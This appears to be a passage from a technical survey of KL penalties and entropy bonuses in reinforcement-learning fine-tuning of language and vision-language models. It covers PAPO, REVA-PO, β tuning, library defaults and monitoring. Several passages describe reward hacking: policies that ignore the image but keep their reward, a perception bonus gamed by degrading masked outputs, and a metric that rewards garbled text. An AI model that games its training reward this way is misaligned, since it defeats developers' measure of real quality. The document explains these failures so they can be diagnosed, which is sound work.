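Suppose a 200-word answer about a chart contains just one word, "left" or "right", that depends on the image. The reference model gives the correct word a probability of 0.8. The table compares it with two policies that match it on every other word. The last column is the KL divergence between a model's output with the image and its output without it, assuming each model gives both words a probability of 0.5 when the image is hidden.

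| Model | Probability of the correct word | KL from the reference | Entropy | KL from its own output without the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.8 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Ignores the picture | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Reads the picture better | 0.99 | 0.181 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

At β = 0.01, the KL penalty lowers the objective by only 0.002 for a policy that ignores the image, and by almost as much for one that reads the image better than the reference model does. An entropy bonus favours the policy that ignores the image, because information from the image makes the next word more certain. The reward can correct this only if the answer depends on the image. When the question's text reveals the answer, or a guess is often right, a policy can largely stop using the image and keep its reward.

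Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, measured the quantity in the last column for every token that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote on a set of visual maths problems. Only a small fraction of tokens depended strongly on the image, and these were mostly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives. *Don't Blink* (2026) describes how attention to the text increasingly competes with attention to the image, because the text grows while the image stays fixed. A model may then disregard the image and still answer with low entropy, so monitoring entropy would not reveal the problem.

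In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter model they had trained with GRPO and a KL penalty. They attributed 67% of the errors to misreading the image and blamed the objective for giving the model no incentive to read it well. They counted errors only in the trained model, so the figure doesn't show that RL made the model's perception worse.

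### A KL term that training maximises

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, rewards the policy for depending on the image:

1. The policy writes five responses to each question with the full image, and the program calculates their advantages as in GRPO.
2. The program divides the image into small square patches and blacks out 60% of them at random.
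3. It runs the policy on the same responses again with the masked image, which gives a second probability for every token.
4. It adds γ·KL(π‖π_mask) to the objective, where π_mask is the current policy with the masked image and γ sets the weight.

Because of the plus sign in step 4, training pushes the two distributions apart instead of pulling them together. In the chart example, the new term would favour the policy that reads the picture better and give nothing to the one that ignores it. PAPO needs no extra labels or reward model, but it raised the time per training step for the 7-billion-parameter model from 259 to 367 seconds.

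The policy can also increase this KL by getting worse on the masked image, and the KL has no upper limit. Suppose the best policy in the table lowers the correct word's probability under the masked image from 0.5 to 0.0001. The KL rises from 0.64 to 9.1 nats, and at γ = 0.02 the bonus rises from 0.013 to 0.18, even though the policy's answers to the full image haven't changed.

The estimator may strengthen the incentive for this exploit. Wang and colleagues give it as ρ − 1 − log ρ with ρ = π/π_mask, but for samples from π, Schulman's k3 uses the inverse ratio. The printed version averages to the chi-squared divergence minus the KL, which grows much faster than the KL when the masked policy assigns a token low probability. In the example, one correct word would contribute about 9,900 before weighting. If the training code follows the printed formula, a few such tokens could dominate an update.

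Training collapsed when γ was too high. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% accuracy at γ = 0.02 but 34.4% at γ = 0.04, and the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed at 0.02. After collapsing, the larger model inserted irrelevant words and numbers into its reasoning. Masking the whole image caused collapse sooner than masking part of it.

As the collapse developed, entropy rose under both the full and the masked image. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract both entropies from the objective, which is the opposite of an entropy bonus. They compared remedies on the 7-billion-parameter model at γ = 0.02:

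| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO without the perception term | 58.8% |
| PAPO with a stronger KL penalty towards the reference | 60.4% |
| PAPO with an entropy penalty for the full image | 61.1% |
| PAPO with entropy penalties for both images | 61.7% |

Penalising only the entropy for the masked image delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The program computes this term on tokens that the policy sampled with the full image, so it isn't strictly an entropy. Its average is H(π) + KL(π‖π_mask), so penalising it also penalises the KL divergence, which works directly against the perception term.

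### How much does the perception term add?

Wang and colleagues also removed the ordinary KL penalty, which had a β of 0.01. The table gives average accuracy over their benchmarks.

| Method | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the KL penalty | 47.9% | 58.8% |
| PAPO with the KL penalty | 49.9% | 61.7% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 50.2% | 61.3% |
| PAPO without the KL penalty | 53.2% | 61.5% |

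Dropping the KL penalty helped about as much as adding the perception term. Without the penalty, PAPO beat GRPO by 3.0 points on the smaller model but by only 0.2 on the larger one. The PAPO runs also used entropy penalties, which the GRPO runs did not. On the larger model, PAPO gained 1.2 points on the tasks that depend most on vision and lost 0.7 on the others.

The paper's largest gain, 17.5% in relative terms, is over DAPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. DAPO averaged 55.0% and PAPO 63.2%, but the DAPO run collapsed late in training. Adding an entropy penalty to DAPO raised its score to 62.3%, so the perception term accounts for at most about one point of the eight-point gap.

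There is better evidence that PAPO changes the kind of mistake a model makes. Models trained with PAPO made 30.5% fewer perception errors than those trained with GRPO. When Wang and colleagues followed up 60 questions on which the GRPO model had made perception errors, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly and made a different kind of error on another 25%.

Huang and colleagues use the same kind of KL to select tokens instead of maximising it, so the policy has no direct incentive to raise the divergence. Their method updates only the 40% of tokens in each response that depend most on the image, and gives somewhat larger updates to responses with a high average dependence. They still applied an entropy penalty, with a coefficient of 0.06, to both their method and the baseline to keep training stable.

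### REVA-PO and chest X-rays

In *REVA-PO*, Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026) kept the ordinary KL penalty but varied its weight and reset its reference model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct to write chest X-ray reports, starting from a version already trained on radiologists' reports. The reward was BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words a report shares with the radiologist's.

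The model writes four reports for each X-ray, and each report gets its own β. The program averages the reference model's entropy over the report's tokens, then rescales the four averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If h is the rescaled value, the weights on MIMIC-CXR, the larger of two datasets, are

β = 0.10 − 0.05h for a report that scores above the group's average

β = 0.10 + 0.02h for a report that scores below it

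Where the reference model was uncertain, the penalty is cut by up to half for a good report and raised by up to 20% for a bad one. This is meant to leave room for useful discoveries and pull the policy back from bad ones. But entropy measures the reference model's uncertainty at each position, not the probability it assigned to the report's words. Rescaling within a group of four also stretches tiny differences in entropy to the full range.

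Every three passes through the training data, the method copies the weights with the best validation score into both the policy and the reference model. Unlike ProRL's resets, this copying carries a recent fault in the policy into the new reference model only if the validation score does not reflect it. That score combines several wording metrics with RadGraph F1, which measures agreement with the radiologist on clinical findings and the relations between them.

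The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert F1 measures agreement on 14 diagnostic categories.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| REVA-PO | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| Constant β | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| No resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |

The best earlier methods had scored 0.136, 0.484 and 0.218 on the three measures. Without the KL penalty, the reward fell towards zero early in training, and without resets, training collapsed after about 6,000 steps. The scores for those two runs probably come from checkpoints before the collapse.

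Guo and colleagues say that resets stop the KL term from dominating the gradient. That dominance is likely here because they put k3 in the loss, as ProRL did, but with a β about a thousand times larger. The benefit of separate weights is less certain, because the weights average slightly less than the constant β of 0.10 and the comparison doesn't include a constant β equal to that average.

The KL penalty also did not remove the need for a sound reward. Guo and colleagues considered RadGraph F1 as the reward, but found that it scored a garbled list of repeated medical words at 0.75 and a readable, accurate report at 0.50. BLEU-4 ranked the accurate report higher.

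Higher clinical scores don't prove that the model relies more on the X-ray. The prompt also listed the findings that a separate classifier had predicted, so some of the diagnostic information reached the model as text.

### Conflicting results on the KL penalty

REVA-PO weakens the penalty on good responses, but *GuirlVG* (2025) strengthens it. *GuirlVG* trained Qwen2.5-VL to locate items on a computer screen and multiplied β by the response's reward divided by the highest possible reward, so the KL penalty rises from zero for a response with no reward to full strength for a perfect one. The rationale is that the penalty should be strongest where the reward has the most influence on the model. *GuirlVG* reports its best results with this rule, ahead of a tuned constant β. Since opposite rules each beat a constant β on their own task, neither result establishes which responses need the stronger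 penalty.

Other studies changed a constant β or dropped the term:

- *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) varied the coefficient around its default of 0.01, and also removed it, while training its own variant of GRPO on 5,000 visual reasoning examples. Average accuracy moved by no more than 0.2%.
- *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two large open models, says that KL divergence usually rises faster in vision-language models than in text-only ones. Suppressing the rise noticeably limited the models' abilities, so the developers removed the penalty. They give no scores for the comparison.
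- *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move to a target viewpoint. Its success rate was 24.8% after supervised training, but RL reduced it to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01.

The last result shows a penalty limiting damage that RL itself caused. Keeping the supervised model would have been better than either run.

As with text, the KL penalty seems easiest to drop when a program can check a short final answer. REVA-PO, which needed the penalty, used a reward based on overlapping phrases, a much rougher measure of quality. But the tasks and coefficients differ too much between studies to isolate the effect of the reward. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), for example, used a β of 0.0001, a thousandth of REVA-PO's base value.

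### Entropy in visual tasks

Entropy may fall less in image tasks than in text reasoning. *The Role of Entropy in Visual Grounding* (2025) compared reasoning with visual grounding, in which a model gives the location of an object in an image. Entropy dropped to very low values after training on reasoning but stayed consistently higher after training on grounding. The paper's explanation is that grounding responses with high advantages often had low probabilities. This fits the covariance formula, so the positive-advantage tokens that Jin and colleagues blame for entropy collapse in text models can raise entropy in grounding. The paper's method can therefore either penalise or encourage unlikely responses.

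Entropy bonuses have caused the same trouble in models that take images as in text models. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* added a bonus to promote diversity but removed it because it could lead to garbled output and then to collapse. Raising the upper clipping bound helped prevent excessive entropy collapse, as it had in text models.

Several findings from text models have no counterpart yet in models that take images. None of these ablations compares k1 with k3, compares forward with reverse KL, or counts how many different correct answers a model can give. They also don't train one model at several values of β and measure how much its responses change when the image is masked, which would show directly whether the ordinary penalty keeps the model using the image.

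The indirect evidence on that point is mixed. When Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, accuracy on the most vision-dependent tasks rose from 43.0% to 45.5% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 57.9% for the larger one. But in Lai and colleagues' experiments, the model trained without a penalty was much worse at judging which objects were in an image when it reasoned before answering.

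## How are the coefficients set and monitored?

Developers usually choose β and α by trial, starting from a published value or a library's default. Copying a value from another project is risky, because the same β can penalize strongly in one program and negligibly in another. TRL and verl, two widely used open-source training libraries, apply neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus by default. Developers who use neither still need to measure KL divergence and entropy, because both can reveal a failing run.

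### What a value of β means

If the policy drifts from the reference model by 0.01 nats per token, the drift over a 2,000-token response totals 20 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.02, which is small compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 1, as large as the reward. A 200-token response with the same drift per token would have a penalty of only 0.1 at β = 0.05, so a β that suits short answers can be far too strong for long reasoning.

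This calculation sums the KL over all the tokens. If a program instead subtracts β times the average KL per token from the response's reward, the penalty for the same drift is 2,000 times smaller. A β of 0.001 on the sum has the same effect as a β of 2 on the average.

GRPO's loss averages both the advantage term and the KL estimate over tokens. This divides both by the same number, so their balance doesn't change. A logged KL term of 0.00001 is not necessarily negligible, because the averaging also shrinks the reward's part of the gradient.

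The averaging method affects which responses count most. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for GRPO in TRL, describes several methods. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 900. The original GRPO averages within each response first, so each response gets half the weight, and a token in the short response counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. TRL's default averages over all the tokens in the batch, which gives the long response 90% of the weight.

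Normalising the rewards also changes the effect of a given β. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but does not rescale a KL penalty in the loss. If half the answers in a group are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the gap between right and wrong answers grows from 1 to 2, and the penalty is half as strong as it would be against the raw rewards. If one answer in eight is right, the gap grows to about 3. The penalty is therefore relatively weak on problems that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. TRL can instead divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives β the same relative strength for every prompt in the batch.

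A learned reward model has no natural scale, so Ziegler and colleagues normalised theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's text. With this scaling, β is the number of standard deviations of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, a drift of 20 nats from the reference model improves the penalised objective only if it raises the reward by more than two standard deviations.

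### A fixed β, a controller or a budget

The simplest approach is to fix β for the whole run. This sets the price of moving away from the reference model but not the distance the policy ends up moving. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

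e = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β·(1 + 0.1·e)

Here "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. In one experiment the target was 8 nats. Suppose β starts at 0.1 and the first measurement is 12 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2, so β rises to 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the next measurement is 9 nats, the error is 0.125 and β rises to 0.102 × 1.0125 = 0.1033. Because β changes by at most 2% per update, it takes about 35 updates to double. A sudden jump in KL can therefore cause damage before β has risen enough to counter it.

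The controller pushes the KL up toward the target as well as limiting it. The KL is zero at the start of training, so β falls by 2% per update until the KL nears the target. After 50 such updates, β is at 36% of its starting value. Even if the policy could get nearly all the available reward at a KL of 3 nats, the controller would keep weakening the penalty until the KL reached the target of 8.

The effect of a KL target also depends on response length. Ziegler and colleagues' model wrote 24-token continuations, so a target of 8 nats allowed a third of a nat per token. Over 2,000 tokens, the same target allows only 0.004 nats per token. If responses get longer during training, a fixed target per response becomes stricter for each token, while a fixed target per token allows the total divergence to grow.

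According to Lambert, developers have mostly returned to a small fixed β or no KL term. TRL has removed its adaptive controller, and open-instruct, the library behind *Tulu 3*, applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. Some libraries still offer an adaptive controller. OpenDILab's *kl controller* describes one that is based on Ziegler and colleagues' method and takes a starting coefficient, a target and a "horizon".

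A developer can also train with little or no penalty and stop when the divergence from the original model reaches a set limit, such as 20 nats per response. This requires measuring the divergence only occasionally, and Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that it may work as well as a penalty when the reward is learned. But stopping ends training on every prompt, including those on which the policy has barely changed. A penalty balances reward against divergence on each prompt, and it gradually reverses changes that do not increase the reward.

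Developers can control entropy in the same three ways. They can fix α, but entropy then settles at a level that varies greatly between datasets. They can use the adaptive methods described earlier, which raise α when entropy falls below a target. They can also stop training at a minimum entropy, but this is less attractive because accuracy can keep improving after most of the entropy has gone, as it did in Cui and colleagues' long runs.

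### Published values and library defaults

The table lists the KL penalties in several published recipes. DeepSeek-R1 is an open reasoning model from the developers of *DeepSeekMath*.

| Recipe | Reward | β | Estimator and placement | Normalisation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Learned | Constant, or adjusted to a target | k1 in the reward | Mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's text |
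| InstructGPT | Learned | 0.02 | k1 in the reward | Shifted so that human demonstrations average 0 |
| *DeepSeekMath* | Learned | 0.04 | k3 in the loss | Divided by the group's standard deviation |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly a program | 0.001 | k3 in the loss | Divided by the group's standard deviation |
| ProRL | Program | 0.0001 | k3 in the loss | Divided by the group's standard deviation |
| Shah and colleagues, fresh samples | Program | 0.05 to 1 | k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss | Baseline subtracted, no division |
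| Shah and colleagues, asynchronous | Program | 0.005 | k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss | Baseline subtracted, no division |

DeepSeek-R1's β is a fortieth of *DeepSeekMath*'s, but its responses can be much longer, so the KL penalty per response could be nearly the same. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives example settings for training in the style of DeepSeek-R1, with β = 0.001 and responses of up to 32,768 tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of that length would drift by 328 nats and have a penalty of 0.33. With the same drift per token and β = 0.04, a 1,000-token response would have a penalty of 0.4.

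Many recent recipes, including DAPO and Magistral, set β to zero for the reasons given earlier. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* also sets it to zero for GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates one probability ratio per response instead of one per token.

Library defaults have moved in the same direction. The table is based on Hugging Face's GRPO page, verl's *Config Explanation* (updated on 1 October 2026) and an example command for maths training in OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*. The example's values may differ from OpenRLHF's defaults.

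| Library | KL penalty | Estimator, if the penalty is on | Entropy coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL, GRPO | Off (β = 0) | k3 in the loss | No such setting |
| verl | Off | k3 in the loss (β = 0.001) or k1 in the reward | 0 |
| OpenRLHF, example | On (β = 0.00001) | k2 in the loss | 0 |

Defaults differ between algorithms as well as libraries. Swift, another training library, has a default KL coefficient of 0.05 for PPO. Shah and colleagues note that Prime-RL, which they used for asynchronous training, seems to have removed its KL term.

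Setting every value explicitly is safer than relying on defaults. For a penalty in the reward, verl's page gives a coefficient of 0.005 in its sample configuration but 0.001 in the explanation below it. An earlier version of verl's *Config Explanation* had an entropy coefficient of 0.001, so an old run may have included an entropy bonus that its developers never chose. Option names can also be misleading. In verl, "kl" means k1 and "low_var_kl" means k3, and adding a plus sign to either name keeps the estimator's value but uses the gradient of k2.

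Developers of closed models disclose little about these settings. OpenAI described its KL penalty for GPT-2 and InstructGPT, but the system cards of recent closed models generally outline the training without giving β or α. *Magistral* is a partial exception because it reports β and the clipping bounds, although Mistral did not release the weights of the larger of its two models. Published values may therefore be a poor guide to how companies train their most capable models.

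### Choosing a value

A developer can estimate a reasonable range for β from a short trial run:

1. Fix the reward scale, the estimator, its placement and the method of averaging. Changing any of these later changes what β means.
2. Train briefly with β = 0 and measure the gain in reward and the KL per response.
3. Divide the gain by the KL. If accuracy rises by 0.3 while the policy drifts by 20 nats, a β of 0.015 would cancel the whole gain.
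4. Try zero and several values below that figure, such as 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.005. With 20 nats of drift, these would cost 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.
5. Repeat the best settings with other random seeds, choose between them on validation problems, and report the result on separate test problems.

If the best value is at the edge of the range tested, the developer should extend the range. For example, the lowest positive β that Shah and colleagues tried with fresh samples was 0.05, and the trend in their scores suggests that the best β may be lower.

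It also helps to compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the reference model. A run with a small β may look better at the end only because its policy has moved further, and a run with a larger β might catch up with more training.

Because a KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, changing β and α together makes the results hard to interpret. A sensible order is to choose β with α at zero, then add an entropy bonus only if entropy collapses and pass@k falls. A sweep on a smaller model takes less compute, but the best coefficient may differ for a larger one.

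### What to record

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives code that estimates the KL of a response by summing k1 over its tokens. Averaging this sum over many responses gives the KL per response, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the KL per token. Recording both shows whether a rise in KL per response comes from longer responses or from a larger change at each token.

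k1 is worth recording even if the loss uses k3, because a single unusual token can cause a sudden rise in k3. In the earlier example from ProRL, one token had a k3 of about 9,990. In a 2,000-token response, that token alone would raise the average k3 by about 5 nats per token but lower the average k1 by less than 0.005. The token may still have a large effect on the update.

Training libraries don't always log these figures by default. TRL records entropy but reports KL only when β is above zero. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to settings and metrics, lists the entropy calculation as off by default. A developer who trains without a penalty can still estimate KL by loading the original model at intervals and using it to score a few hundred responses.

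It is also useful to record response length, reward on held-out prompts, pass@1 and pass@k. Held-out reward shows whether the model has merely learned the training prompts, but it cannot detect reward hacking, because the same flawed reward scores the new responses. Detecting reward hacking requires a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or tests not used in training. Small changes may be noise. With 200 test problems, one attempt at each and an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points.

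### What the patterns suggest

The table gives likely explanations for common patterns. These are starting points for an investigation, since several causes can produce the same curve.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| KL is above zero before the first update | The program treats the policy and the reference model differently | Turn off dropout, and use the same temperature and scoring program for both |
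| KL jumps within a few updates | A few extreme tokens, or updates that are too large | Compare k1 with k3, then lower the learning rate |
| KL per response rises but KL per token does not | Responses are getting longer | Check whether the extra length improves accuracy |
| Entropy is near zero and pass@k is falling | The policy has settled on a few solutions | Use one update per batch, or loosen the upper clipping bound |
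| Entropy and length rise together | Responses are becoming incoherent | Read some responses, then lower α if there is an entropy bonus |
| Reward rises while held-out quality falls | Reward hacking | Return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the reward |

Dropout, in the first row, randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so two identical models can give the same text different probabilities. Temperature can cause a similar mismatch. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature below 1 and avoided the problem by building that temperature into the initial model.

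Evidence that the policy has stopped learning is a better reason to intervene than low entropy, which is not enough on its own. TRL reports the share of samples from groups in which every response earned the same reward. If this share is close to 100%, the policy has almost no nonzero advantages to learn from. Harder problems (if most of those groups are all right) or easier ones (if most are all wrong) may then help more than a change to α.

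TRL separately reports the average length of responses that ended on their own. If the overall average rises but this one does not, the growth probably comes from responses that hit the length limit. In his guide to diagnosing failed runs, Verma recommends checking entropy, the spread of rewards and response length together when entropy collapses and then explodes. His advice comes from runs on one or a few GPUs, so it may not cover every problem in large runs.

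When the reward rises but evaluations get worse, Verma suggests examining the parts of the reward separately and auditing the model's behaviour. Raising β instead would leave the flaw in the reward. Reading the highest-scoring responses is a quick way to start the audit. Lambert's list of visible signs of over-optimisation includes repeated text, switches of language, too many special characters, and readable mathematical reasoning with extremely wrong answers.

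### The cost of the reference model

A KL penalty requires the reference model's probabilities for every response. The program can't calculate them in advance, because the policy generates new responses throughout training.

In a common setup, a frozen reference model takes up 2 bytes per parameter, while the policy's weights, gradients and optimiser data take up about 16. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is 14 GB for the reference model and 112 GB for the policy. verl recommends offloading the reference model if it has more than 7 billion parameters, which means keeping it in the computer's main memory and moving it to the GPU when needed. This saves GPU memory but takes extra time.

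Scoring tokens with the reference model also takes computation. By a standard approximation, running a model over a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on that token takes six. Scoring therefore adds two operations per parameter to the eight needed for generation and training, an increase of 25%. Running time usually increases by less, because the reference model scores all the tokens of a response at once, while the policy has to generate them one by one.

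Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) removes most of the extra memory needed for a reference model. It freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter, which adds the product of two narrow matrices to each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. Because the original weights don't change, the program can switch the adapter off to get the reference model's probabilities and switch it on again to train the policy. This avoids storing a second copy of the weights, but the program still has to run the model an extra time.

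According to verl, a saved adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 150 MiB, compared with about 54 GiB for the full model. Resetting the reference model therefore also takes little storage, because the program can save a copy of the current adapter to use as the new reference. If an earlier stage of training also used an adapter, the developer must first merge it into the weights or keep it switched on. Otherwise, switching off all the adapters gives the model from before that stage, and the penalty pulls the policy towards the wrong reference.
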